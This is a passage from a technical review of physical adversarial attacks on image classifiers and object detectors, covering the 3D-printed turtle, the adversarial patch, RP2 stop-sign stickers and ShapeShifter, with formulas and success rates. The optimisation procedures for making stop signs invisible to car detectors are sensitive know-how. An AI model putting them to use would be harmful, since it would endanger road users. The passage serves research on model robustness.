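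For objects that Athalye and colleagues meant to print, the random views included any rotation, backgrounds of different colours, and brightness from half to twice the normal level. The program also scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, because even commercial colour 3D printers reproduced the textures with large errors. Sharif and colleagues had designed their glasses to favour colours that the printer could reproduce, whereas Athalye and colleagues looked for a texture that still worked when the colours came out wrong. This suited a printer whose errors varied from one print to the next.

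In simulation, 1,000 altered flat images received the target label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 200 altered 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers also printed two objects, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times. The table shows how Inception v3 labelled the photographs.

| Object | Target label | Target | Another wrong label | Correct label |
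|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

When the attack failed to produce its target label, the classifier often chose a related one. For the turtle, the most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

The researchers' own announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by the MIT student research group labsix, overstates these results. According to the announcement, the classifier labels the turtle a rifle from every viewpoint, but 18 of the 100 photographs got a different label. The announcement also reports that an ordinary turtle was consistently labeled "turtle", so the texture must be responsible for the errors.

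The photographs are better evidence about angle than about distance. The researchers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, so the pictures cover many angles, though not a random sample of them. The simulated camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, and the distance to a sign changes far more than that as a car approaches it.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle's texture works only on that turtle. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) used a variant of EOT to make a printed pattern that an attacker could put in any scene. It dropped the requirement that the perturbation be faint. The patch replaces the pixels it covers, and the attacker can choose its colours freely.

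They write A(p, x, l, t) for the picture that results when a program applies the transformation t (a rotation and a rescaling) to the patch p and pastes it into the image x at the location l. The best patch solves

maximise E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

with the average taken over random images x, locations l and transformations t. Ordinary EOT averages over views of one object. Here each step also brings in new photographs of unrelated things, so the patch can't rely on any particular background. A mask lets the attacker choose the shape of the patch.

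The patch doesn't have to resemble the object in the picture or cover any of it. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may contain several items but has only one label, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient. A patch can exploit this by being more salient than any real object. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a banana a score of 10 for "banana" and 2 for "toaster". If a patch at the edge of the picture raises the "toaster" score to 14, the probability of "toaster" becomes about 98%, even though the "banana" score hasn't changed.

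This explanation depends on the classifier having to choose a single label. Brown and colleagues therefore expected that a detector would label the patch itself a toaster and still find the other objects.

"Adversarial Patch" first tested its patches digitally on five networks trained on everyday images. One patch was trained on all five networks, and others were trained on a single network or on four, with the fifth held back as an unseen target. For each patch size, the patch was pasted at random places in 400 test images. A photograph of a real toaster, used as the control, fooled the networks much less often than the computed patches did, so the effect doesn't come merely from adding a picture of the target. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign remained largely effective.

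The physical test was much smaller. Brown and colleagues printed the patch on a standard colour printer and placed it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16, one of the five networks used to make the patch, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that they had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that this may be because they did not allow for printing errors.

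Brown and colleagues wrote that an attacker would not need to know the camera angle, the lighting or the type of classifier in advance. Their physical evidence doesn't fully support this claim, since it consists of demonstrations without a success rate, and the instructions for the printable version advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

In the same year Eykholt's group worked on an attack that someone could carry out on a real object already in place, such as a stop sign. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) begins, like EOT, with an attack on one image:

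minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ its size, f the classifier, y\* the target label, and J the loss, which is low when the classifier's output is close to y\*. The constant λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the perturbation small. Eykholt and colleagues adapt this to physical objects in the full version:

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y\*)]

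M is the mask, a grid the same size as the classifier's input, with ones where the attacker may put stickers and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M, entry by entry, removes the perturbation from the background and from any part of the sign that must stay untouched. The first term therefore measures only what remains of the perturbation. The mask can also be shaped like graffiti, so that passers-by mistake the stickers for ordinary vandalism.

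NPS is the non-printability score from Sharif's work on glasses, which is low when the printer can reproduce every colour in the perturbation.

The last term averages the classification loss over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. The function Tᵢ fits the perturbation to each picture. For example, if the sign in one picture is tilted by 10 degrees, Tᵢ tilts the stickers by 10 degrees before the program adds them.

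Eykholt and colleagues photographed real road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then made more versions by randomly cropping the pictures, changing their brightness and applying spatial transformations. They argued that synthetic changes alone, as in EOT, may miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs is expensive and sometimes infeasible. They also noted that it was unclear how to extend the method to solid objects, where the texture relates to the picture in a more complicated way than on a flat surface. Neither group compared the two approaches on the same object.

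#### Finding places for the stickers

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that an attack's success depended on where they put the mask. They suspected that a classifier relies more on some parts of a sign than on others, and looked for the vulnerable parts in two steps.

In the first step, the mask covers the whole sign, and the attack measures the perturbation by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Keeping this norm small concentrates the perturbation in a few places. Suppose the attack needs a total effect of 4, and each unit of change has an effect of 2 at pixel A and 1 at pixel B. Changing A alone by 2 units gives an L1 norm of 2. Changing A by 1.6 and B by 0.8 has the same effect but gives a norm of 2.4, so the norm is smaller when B is left unchanged.

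The researchers then looked at where the changes had gathered and placed sticker-shaped masks there. In the second step, the program computes the perturbation again inside the mask, this time with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, changing A alone has an L2 norm of 2, while the mixed change has a norm of √(1.6² + 0.8²), or about 1.79. The L2 norm therefore spreads the change over the available area, which suits a sticker that will be visible anyway. A person still has to choose the shape and exact position of the mask between the two steps.

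### Stop signs in front of two classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues built two road-sign classifiers as targets. LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA, an American dataset. It was right on 91% of the test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and was right on 95.7%. Since the researchers had no German stop sign to experiment on, they replaced the benchmark's stop signs with American ones from LISA. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 99.4% of their own 181 photographs of stop signs.

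Shepherd argues in *Three Paper Thursday* that the experiment's results are hard to reproduce because the researchers altered both datasets without explaining the specific changes. This criticism seems too strong for the published paper, which gives the main change to each dataset and the reason for it.

For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The angles went up to 60 degrees at 5 feet, 30 degrees at 10 feet, and 15 degrees at 15 and 20 feet. From 25 feet onwards, all the photographs were head-on. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to an unaltered sign from the same position.

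For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on it. All of the attacks were white-box.

| Perturbation | Classifier | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with faint changes | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
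| Stickers resembling "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |

The poster improves on Kurakin's experiment. It covers the whole sign, but its perturbation stays off the background and is designed to work from many views. It was far more successful than the targeted attacks on photographs by Kurakin and colleagues, which had weak results, although a classifier with 17 labels is also an easier target than one with 1,000.

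The graffiti failed four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet and an angle of 30 degrees. From 15 feet outwards it succeeded every time. The failures hardly matter for an attack on a car, because a car 5 feet from a stop sign has no time left to react. The abstract stickers had a 100% success rate on LISA-CNN, but the margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" had a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. GTSRB-CNN gave more extreme probabilities, whether the attack succeeded or failed. It gave the target 0.99 in the head-on photographs from 25 feet or more, but at 15 feet and 15 degrees it gave "Stop" 0.90.

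The drive-by tests are closer to the real threat than the stationary ones. A car at 20 miles per hour covers 40 feet in about 1.4 seconds, so the stationary positions correspond only to the very end of an approach. Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to classify a series of frames and take a majority vote. An attack that works on 84.8% of frames would usually win that vote. How often it would do so early enough to matter depends on where in the approach the other 15.2% fall, which the overall rate doesn't show.

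All these percentages describe many views of very few objects. A stationary rate of 80% means that the stickers on one stop sign worked from 12 of 15 positions, not that they would work on 80% of stop signs. Ordinary blur or distance cannot explain the errors, however, because LISA-CNN correctly labelled the unaltered signs from every stationary position and in every frame of two drive-by videos.

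Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand in these tests, which soon drew criticism. With random crops, the abstract stickers still made the classifier output the target class 60% to 70% of the time.

### A microwave and a coffee mug

To test whether RP2 worked beyond road signs and their own small networks, Eykholt and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and Athalye had used. They put a sticker on a microwave oven to make the network label it "phone", and photographed it from ten positions between 2 and 20 feet away. The attack succeeded from nine of them. It failed at 15 feet, where "microwave" had a probability of 0.36 and "phone" 0.20.

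A sticker meant to make the network classify a coffee mug as a "cash machine" succeeded from 10 of 14 positions (71.4%) between 8 and 32 inches away. All four failures were at 24 inches or more, where the network mostly classified the mug as a "pitcher". The top label was never "coffee mug", so an attacker who wanted any wrong label would have succeeded from every position.

The mug and the graffiti therefore failed at opposite ends of their distance ranges. Lu and colleagues had observed that a perturbation tends to work best at a particular distance, and that a coarse pattern may work better from far away than from close up. RP2 widens the range of distances at which a perturbation works, but its effectiveness still depends on distance.

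### What the three methods share

EOT, the adversarial patch and RP2 each need a classifier's gradient to find a single fixed pattern, chosen for its average effect over many views. They differ mainly in what they average over. For the turtle, EOT averages over simulated views of one object. The patch method averages over different photographs and positions within them. RP2 averages over real and altered photographs of one kind of sign, centred in a crop.

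The three attacks also limit the pattern in different ways. Athalye and colleagues kept the turtle recognisable by penalising changes in colour. Brown and colleagues let the patch be as conspicuous as necessary, while Eykholt and colleagues confined large changes to areas where people might expect graffiti. Only RP2 has a separate loss term for printing errors. EOT covers them with random colour shifts, and the patch has no protection against them.

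These differences affected how easily each method could be adapted to detectors. All three needed a new loss, but the patch was already designed to work anywhere in a picture. The original RP2 did not need to do so, because the picture was already cropped around the sign. The same group turned to detectors at the end of 2017. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that they had to simulate more physical conditions than for classifiers, including different positions of the sign in the scene.

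### Later measurements on classifiers

EOT is still a standard part of physical attacks on classifiers, but attackers choose very different ranges of transformations. The traffic-sign attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses rotations of up to ±15 degrees, sizes from 0.9 to 1.1 times the original, brightness from 0.8 to 1.2 and contrast from 0.9 to 1.1. A sign classifier works on a resized crop, so the sign's size in its input may change little with distance, but a distant sign also loses detail, which none of these four changes imitates. The patches in *Vision Transformers* (2025), made for a newer type of network, had to work at 25% to 125% of their original size, under distortions that imitate a slanted view, and with added noise.

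Yuan and Zhang measured how well such patches work in practice. They made targeted patches for a vision transformer using EOT and the usual printing and smoothness terms, then attached the printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each object. With full access to the classifier, the attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs overall, but the success rate varied greatly with distance and angle.

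| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

At close range, the attack succeeded only 0.19% of the time from a steep angle, but simulating the same views by warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into the picture predicted a success rate of 59.85%. Such simulation is common in EOT, and it can keep the whole patch clearly visible when a real patch would be strongly foreshortened or partly hidden. The high success rate from steep angles at 1 to 3 metres doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because the photographs in each group show a different mix of objects and views.

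Eykholt and colleagues had left open whether RP2 would work against a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide some evidence that it does. They made RP2 patches for two fixed target models, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and tested them digitally on four larger, conventionally trained networks. Accuracy fell from at least 96% on clean images to between 44% and 67%, depending on the network and the dataset. They also stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases. These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, so the results aren't comparable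 with the 2017 success rates for a chosen label.

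## The stop-sign dispute and the first attacks on object detectors, 2017 to 2018

For most of 2017, nobody had shown that a physical perturbation could reliably hide a stop sign from an object detector. Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, at the University of Illinois, tried in July with little success. In October they argued that the stop signs altered by Eykholt's group, which had fooled two classifiers, were poor evidence about detectors. By the end of December both groups had made stop signs that a detector often missed, using methods adapted from attacks on classifiers.

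### The July 2017 experiment

Lu and colleagues started with 180 photographs of stop signs that they took from a car. To attack YOLO, they replaced the usual target label with a list as long as YOLO's output and set every entry close to zero, which means that nothing is detected. Otherwise they followed the usual steps for attacking a classifier. They allowed changes of up to 51 brightness levels out of 255, about three times the largest ε in Kurakin's print tests, to rule out small changes as the reason for any failure.

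Since YOLO also missed many of the clean printed signs, they divided the detection rate for perturbed signs by the rate for clean signs at the same distance. A relative rate of 100% means the perturbation made no difference. For the iterative attack at 0.5 metres, the relative rate was 29 ÷ 65, or 45%.

| Model used to compute the attack | Method | Relative rate at 0.5 m | Relative rate at 1.5 m |
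|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Fast gradient sign | 88% | 104% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 45% | 96% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 52% | 118% |
| Sign classifier | Fast gradient sign | 70% | 23% |
| Sign classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 100% | 113% |

L-BFGS is the slower search that Szegedy's group had used in 2013.

All three attacks on YOLO lost their effect at 1.5 metres, but at that distance YOLO found only 28 of the 100 clean prints, so the attacks had few detections to suppress. An attack as strong as the iterative one was at 0.5 metres would have cut the 28 to about 13, but the actual count was 27. The loss of effect is therefore probably real, although a larger print would have tested this better.

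The classifier rows are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier, computed perturbations against it for 30 photographs, and concluded that distance defeats attacks on classifiers too. But according to the caption to their results, YOLO performed every test. The rows therefore measure how well perturbations made for a classifier transfer to a detector, not how the classifier labelled the photographs. The results for the fast attack also don't fit the conclusion, because it worked better from further away. At that distance, YOLO found 7% of the perturbed signs and 30% of the clean ones, or about 2 and 9 of the 30. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the attack's coarser patterns.

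They also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mislabelled a perturbed sign only once, as a "sports ball" for two frames. They argued that a car could cope with such errors by taking a rolling majority vote over recent frames. If a pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, the detector will still recognise the stop sign in most frames.

They acknowledged that their attack had an important weakness because it tried to change every number in YOLO's output, including box coordinates that don't affect whether the sign is found. A better attack would lower only the stop-sign scores.

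Other researchers read the results differently. In the Quartz article *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow said that the perturbations "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, then at Pennsylvania State University, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for many angles. Forsyth himself said the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

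OpenAI's reply that month and the RP2 stop signs both used patterns that work from many views, but they attacked classifiers. They showed that a pattern can still work when the view changes, which Lu's group had doubted, but they did not show this for a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents both attacks as answers to the July result without mentioning that Lu's group had tested a detector.

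### The objection to cropping

Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 stop signs in October. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones, including in full-resolution videos that Eykholt's group supplied on request, though YOLO stopped detecting small, distant signs sooner than Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues published example frames and videos rather than detection rates, and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance tests. This evidence can rule out an attack that works in most frames, but a drop of 10 or 20 percentage points in the detection rate would be hard to see.

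Lu and colleagues' explanation centred on the close crop, which Eykholt's group had resized to 32 by 32 pixels. A sign 200 pixels wide in one photograph and 50 in another is 32 pixels wide in both after resizing, and only the amount of detail differs. The crop can also undo much of the effect of viewing a sign from the side. At an angle of 60 degrees, a square sign appears about half as wide as it is tall, and stretching the crop into a square restores its proportions. Lu and colleagues therefore thought the RP2 tests gave little evidence about the effect of changes in scale and slant.

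A detector has to predict its own boxes, so it does not get such a tidy crop. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the right size but 33 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 6,700 pixels and together cover 13,300, for a ratio of 0.504. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this counts as a correct detection, even though about a third of the sign is outside the box. An adversarial pattern would have to work in many such positions relative to the box.

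Lu and colleagues gave two further reasons why a cropped image might be easier to attack. A 32-by-32 image has only 1,024 pixels, so changing a few of them may be enough to fool a classifier, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. YOLO also uses a sign's surroundings, such as the pole, the kerb and the sky, which stickers on the sign leave unchanged. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues designed the network to predict every box from features of the entire image (*You Only Look Once*, 2015).

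Their wider point, that a road-sign classifier matters only as part of a detector, seems right, though limited. A car could use one model to find signs and a separate classifier to read them, but that classifier would still receive imperfect crops.

Lu and colleagues also thought it implausible that a pattern could remain adversarial over a range of distances and angles, because a network's mistakes would have to be very neatly organised. They argued that a simpler explanation was that cropping had removed the variation. This is the weakest part of their case, because Athalye and Sutskever had already made a cat image that kept its false label from 1× to 5× zoom, in a test where no resizing step undid the zoom.

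Eykholt and colleagues answered the cropping objection by testing the abstract stickers on random crops. They had matched the original crops to the pictures used to compute the stickers, whereas the random crops only had to keep most or all of the sign in view.

| Classifier | Target label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 60% | 100% |

The targeted rates had been 80% to 100% with careful crops, so precise cropping helped the attack but was not essential. The high rates for any wrong label are less informative than they look, because Eykholt and colleagues don't say how often the classifiers misread an unaltered sign in the same random crops. The test also leaves out the differences in resolution and surroundings. Random crops make a classifier's task more like the labelling step of a detector, but the detectors in the October tests still found the signs.

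Lu and colleagues were careful to claim only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Such evidence appeared about two months later.

### What an attack on a detector has to suppress

A classifier makes a mistake when a wrong label gets the highest probability. Suppose stickers on a stop sign lower the probability of "stop" to 0.30 and raise "speed limit" to 0.35, with the rest spread over other labels. The classifier then outputs "speed limit", so the attack succeeds.

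Suppose a detector has three boxes around the same sign, with stop-sign scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. At YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, it keeps only the box that scores 0.30 and reports a stop sign. The attacker has to get every score below 0.25. Lowering the highest score to 0.20 achieves this, unless the same change raises another from 0.10 to 0.26.

An attacker has to deal with more boxes than the detector's final output shows. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If three heavily overlapping boxes score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, only the first appears in the output. But if stickers lower its score to 0.10, the 0.85 box appears instead.

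Detectors produce these boxes in different ways. The original YOLO divides a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 49 cells, each 64 pixels wide, and predicts two boxes per cell. During training, the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's centre moves across the picture from one cell to another, and the pattern has to fool the detector in each of them.

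Faster R-CNN works in two stages. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, in which a small network slides over about 2,400 positions in a typical picture. At each position it evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for about 21,600 candidates in total. It adjusts each candidate's coordinates and estimates whether the box contains an object of any kind. The surviving boxes are called region proposals, and Ren and colleagues used 300 per picture. In the second stage, a classifier labels each proposal and refines its position. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), Faster R-CNN applies non-maximum suppression twice, first to the proposals and then to the labelled boxes.

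A single stop sign can therefore reach the classifier inside many proposals of different sizes and shapes. Each proposal is in effect a different crop, which is the difficulty Lu's group had raised in October.

### Extreme patterns against Faster R-CNN

In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported the first physical adversarial stop signs that Faster R-CNN often missed. They corrected the weakness of their July attack by lowering only the stop-sign scores.

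Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame, so that a program could fit one flat pattern onto all the signs with the right size, slant and brightness. At each step, the program ran Faster R-CNN on the altered frames, computed how each pixel of the pattern affected the stop-sign scores, and averaged the gradients over the frames. It then changed each pixel by one brightness level. Larger steps tended to stall, so the process took hundreds or thousands of these small ones. The printed formula lowers the score of the highest-scoring box in each frame, but Lu and colleagues write that lowering the average score over all stop-sign boxes worked slightly better.

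A barely visible change was enough to hide the stop sign from the detector in a single picture, but a pattern that worked across many frames had to be much stronger. The researchers made three such patterns, printed them at full size and filmed them from a passing car. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected each sign, with a real stop sign nearby as a control.

| Pattern | Found, digital test | Found, printed sign | Found, real sign nearby |
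|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for changing the sign | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Penalty for changing the sign | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Same penalty, many more steps | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly when the program pasted them into frames, but only the one computed with many more steps, which Lu and colleagues called extreme, had a clear effect in print. Comparison with the control, a real sign, slightly understates the effect of the other two, because the printed signs were 30 inches across and the real one only 20, and detectors find larger signs more easily.

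Detection depended heavily on the background. With trees behind it, Faster R-CNN found the extreme sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the extreme sign in 65 of 132 frames and the real one in 80 of 128. At close range against the sky, it found the extreme sign in 48 of 51 frames. Lu and colleagues suspected that the dark pattern blended into the trees. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) made the same criticism more bluntly in *ShapeShifter*, writing that even a person would find the sign hard to see. Part of the attack's success may therefore be ordinary camouflage.

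Lu and colleagues also tried to confine the pattern to a sticker-sized area. Even in digital tests with very large changes, this fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally, and only when the sign was far away. In a similar digital experiment, a face detector based on Faster R-CNN still found the same face in 16 of 20 new frames when the perturbation was small, but in only 1 of 20 when it was large. Localised patterns on the face failed completely. Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's box prediction acts as a kind of natural defence because it forces an attacker to make large changes.

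### Expectation over Transformation for every region proposal

ShapeShifter, which Chen and colleagues released in April 2018, takes EOT from classifiers to Faster R-CNN. Where EOT asks a classifier for the attacker's label in many random views of an object, ShapeShifter asks for it in every region proposal in each view:

minimise E[(1/m) · Σ L(xᵣ, y′)] + c · ‖tanh(x′) − x₀‖²

Here m is the number of proposals, xᵣ the part of the picture inside proposal r, y′ the target label, and L the classification loss. E averages over random backgrounds and over random positions, rotations and sizes of the sign. The last term measures how far the altered sign is from a normal one, x₀, and the constant c sets its weight. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the program can adjust x′ freely and still get valid pixel values. This use of tanh also came from an attack on classifiers.

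Non-maximum suppression causes a difficulty here. It sorts boxes and deletes some of them, so a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the list as it was and occasionally adds or removes a whole box. Neither result gives a useful gradient. Sharif's group had met a similar problem in the Viola-Jones detector and replaced its hard thresholds with smooth curves. Chen and colleagues took a shortcut instead:

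1. Paste the current sign into a random background, with a random position, rotation and size.
2. Run the first stage of Faster R-CNN and let it discard proposals as usual.
3. Freeze the remaining proposals, as if their coordinates were constants.
4. Label each frozen proposal, average the losses, and trace the gradient back to the sign's pixels.
5. Change the sign slightly and start again with a new view and new proposals.

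Because of the shortcut, the gradient carries no information about how to stop the first stage from proposing the sign, so the attack works entirely by changing the labels that the second stage assigns. Chen and colleagues found that this was enough in practice.

They changed only the sign's red area and left the white letters alone so that it stayed readable. Of the six signs they made, two were meant to pass for a person, two for a sports ball, and two for anything other than a stop sign. One sign in each pair used a small c, which gives a more conspicuous but stronger pattern, and the other used a larger c.

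They photographed the printed signs indoors at the same 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle that Eykholt's group had used. They made the test harder for themselves by ignoring only detections with a confidence below 30%, rather than the software's default of 50%.

| Goal | Pattern | Target label leads | No stop sign, or another label leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Conspicuous | 87% | 93% |
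| Person | Fainter | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | Conspicuous | 40% | 93% |
| Sports ball | Fainter | 27% | 53% |
| Any error | Conspicuous | – | 73% |
| Any error | Fainter | – | 53% |

The contrast between the two strengths supports Lu's view that an attacker must make large changes to fool a detector. When Faster R-CNN did not label the conspicuous sports-ball sign as a sports ball, it usually labelled it "cake". From 5 feet away at a 60-degree angle, the detector recognised all six signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues say this happened because they had not simulated the distortion of a slanted view.

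For the drive-by tests, they set up each conspicuous sign in a car park beside a real stop sign and drove toward the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. They ran Faster R-CNN on every frame.

| Goal | Frames | Target label | Another label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 (36%) | 0 | 284 | 0 |
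| Any error | 367 | – | 6 ("bird") | 361 | 0 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but it recognised an altered sign in only one of 1,217 frames. These results go well beyond those of December 2017. They also answer the July objection about majority voting, because hardly any frame contained a correct detection of an altered sign.

In most of the frames, the detector missed the sign rather than giving it the wrong label the attacker wanted. The difference matters little for a car that should stop. But a real sign is not an ideal control for a printed one. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had noticed that YOLO detected even their unaltered printed signs only at shorter distances than a real sign, which was larger and more reflective. An unaltered print beside the altered one would have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of the paper. The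 paper alone can hardly explain why Faster R-CNN kept missing the signs at close range, though it may explain some of the misses at a distance.

The indoor and outdoor results also differ in places. Indoors, Faster R-CNN labelled the conspicuous any-error sign "stop sign" at 25 feet with 91% confidence, but it never did so in the outdoor drive-by video. The tests used one sign of each kind and one video of each drive, so the frame counts are weak evidence of how a new print would perform on another day.

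The attack also needed access to the model. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors and counted the attack as a failure whenever a detector found any stop sign. For the any-error sign, six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh did so in 12. The person sign transferred better, but the number of photographs in which a detector found a stop sign ranged from 1 to 15. Even among versions of Faster R-CNN, success depended on which network processed the image.

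### Extending RP2 to YOLO v2

Eykholt's group had meanwhile gone back to stickers. In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered sign only when the camera was close to it. Chen and colleagues criticised them for giving neither success rates nor the algorithm. Eykholt and colleagues published the full account in 2018, describing three changes to RP2.

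The new loss looks for the highest stop-sign score anywhere in YOLO's output:

J = max P(s, b, stop sign), over all grid cells s and boxes b

If J is below the threshold, every box is below it and the sign has disappeared. With the scores 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, J is 0.30. The average is 0.15, which is below 0.25 even though the detector still reports the sign. An attack that minimised the average could also lower scores that don't matter. Reducing 0.10 and 0.05 to zero brings the average down to 0.10, but J stays at 0.30 and the detector still reports the sign. However, an attack that minimises J acts on another box only once that box has the highest score, which may be why Lu's group got slightly better results from the average.

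Without the close crop, the first patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture. Eykholt and colleagues therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of the optimisation. Doing this in software, as in EOT, was simpler than using photographs from many angles, because the same operation could move the sign and the stickers together.

The last change was to smooth the pattern. The original penalty on the size of the perturbation produced pixelated stickers, which lost their effect with distance. Eykholt and colleagues replaced it with total variation, a penalty on abrupt colour changes that Sharif's group had used for eyeglass frames. The full problem is now

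minimise λ · TV(M · δ) + NPS + E[J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ))]

with the mask M, the perturbation δ, the printability score NPS and the alignment function Tᵢ all taken over from the classifier version.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one above the word "STOP" and one below it. They filmed each, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture. They computed both patterns for YOLO v2 and ran the videos through Faster R-CNN as a black-box test. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

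| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Both patterns would fool YOLO v2 in a simple majority vote across frames, even outdoors, but neither would fool Faster R-CNN that way outdoors. The transfer rates may also overstate the attack's success, because the version of Faster R-CNN in these tests reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%. A stop sign detected with 75% confidence therefore counted as hidden, whereas Chen and colleagues would have counted it as found. Eykholt and colleagues give no rate for an unaltered sign in the same settings, so the patterns may not have caused all of the misses.

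The stickers did worst when the sign was partly out of the picture, because YOLO v2 often detected the rest of the sign once a sticker had left the camera's view. The poster didn't have this problem, since some of its pattern was always in view. The failure matters little on the road, because a car has usually almost reached a sign that is at the edge of the picture.

Longer distances matter more, but these tests don't cover them. A car at 20 miles per hour covers 30 feet in about a second, so it could still stop in time if its detector recognised the sign from further back. Eykholt and colleagues observed that in poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, the camera recorded the sign's shape, colour and lettering but not the details of the pattern, and the attack failed. They suggested that an attacker might have to change the sign's outline, for example by adding pieces to its edges.

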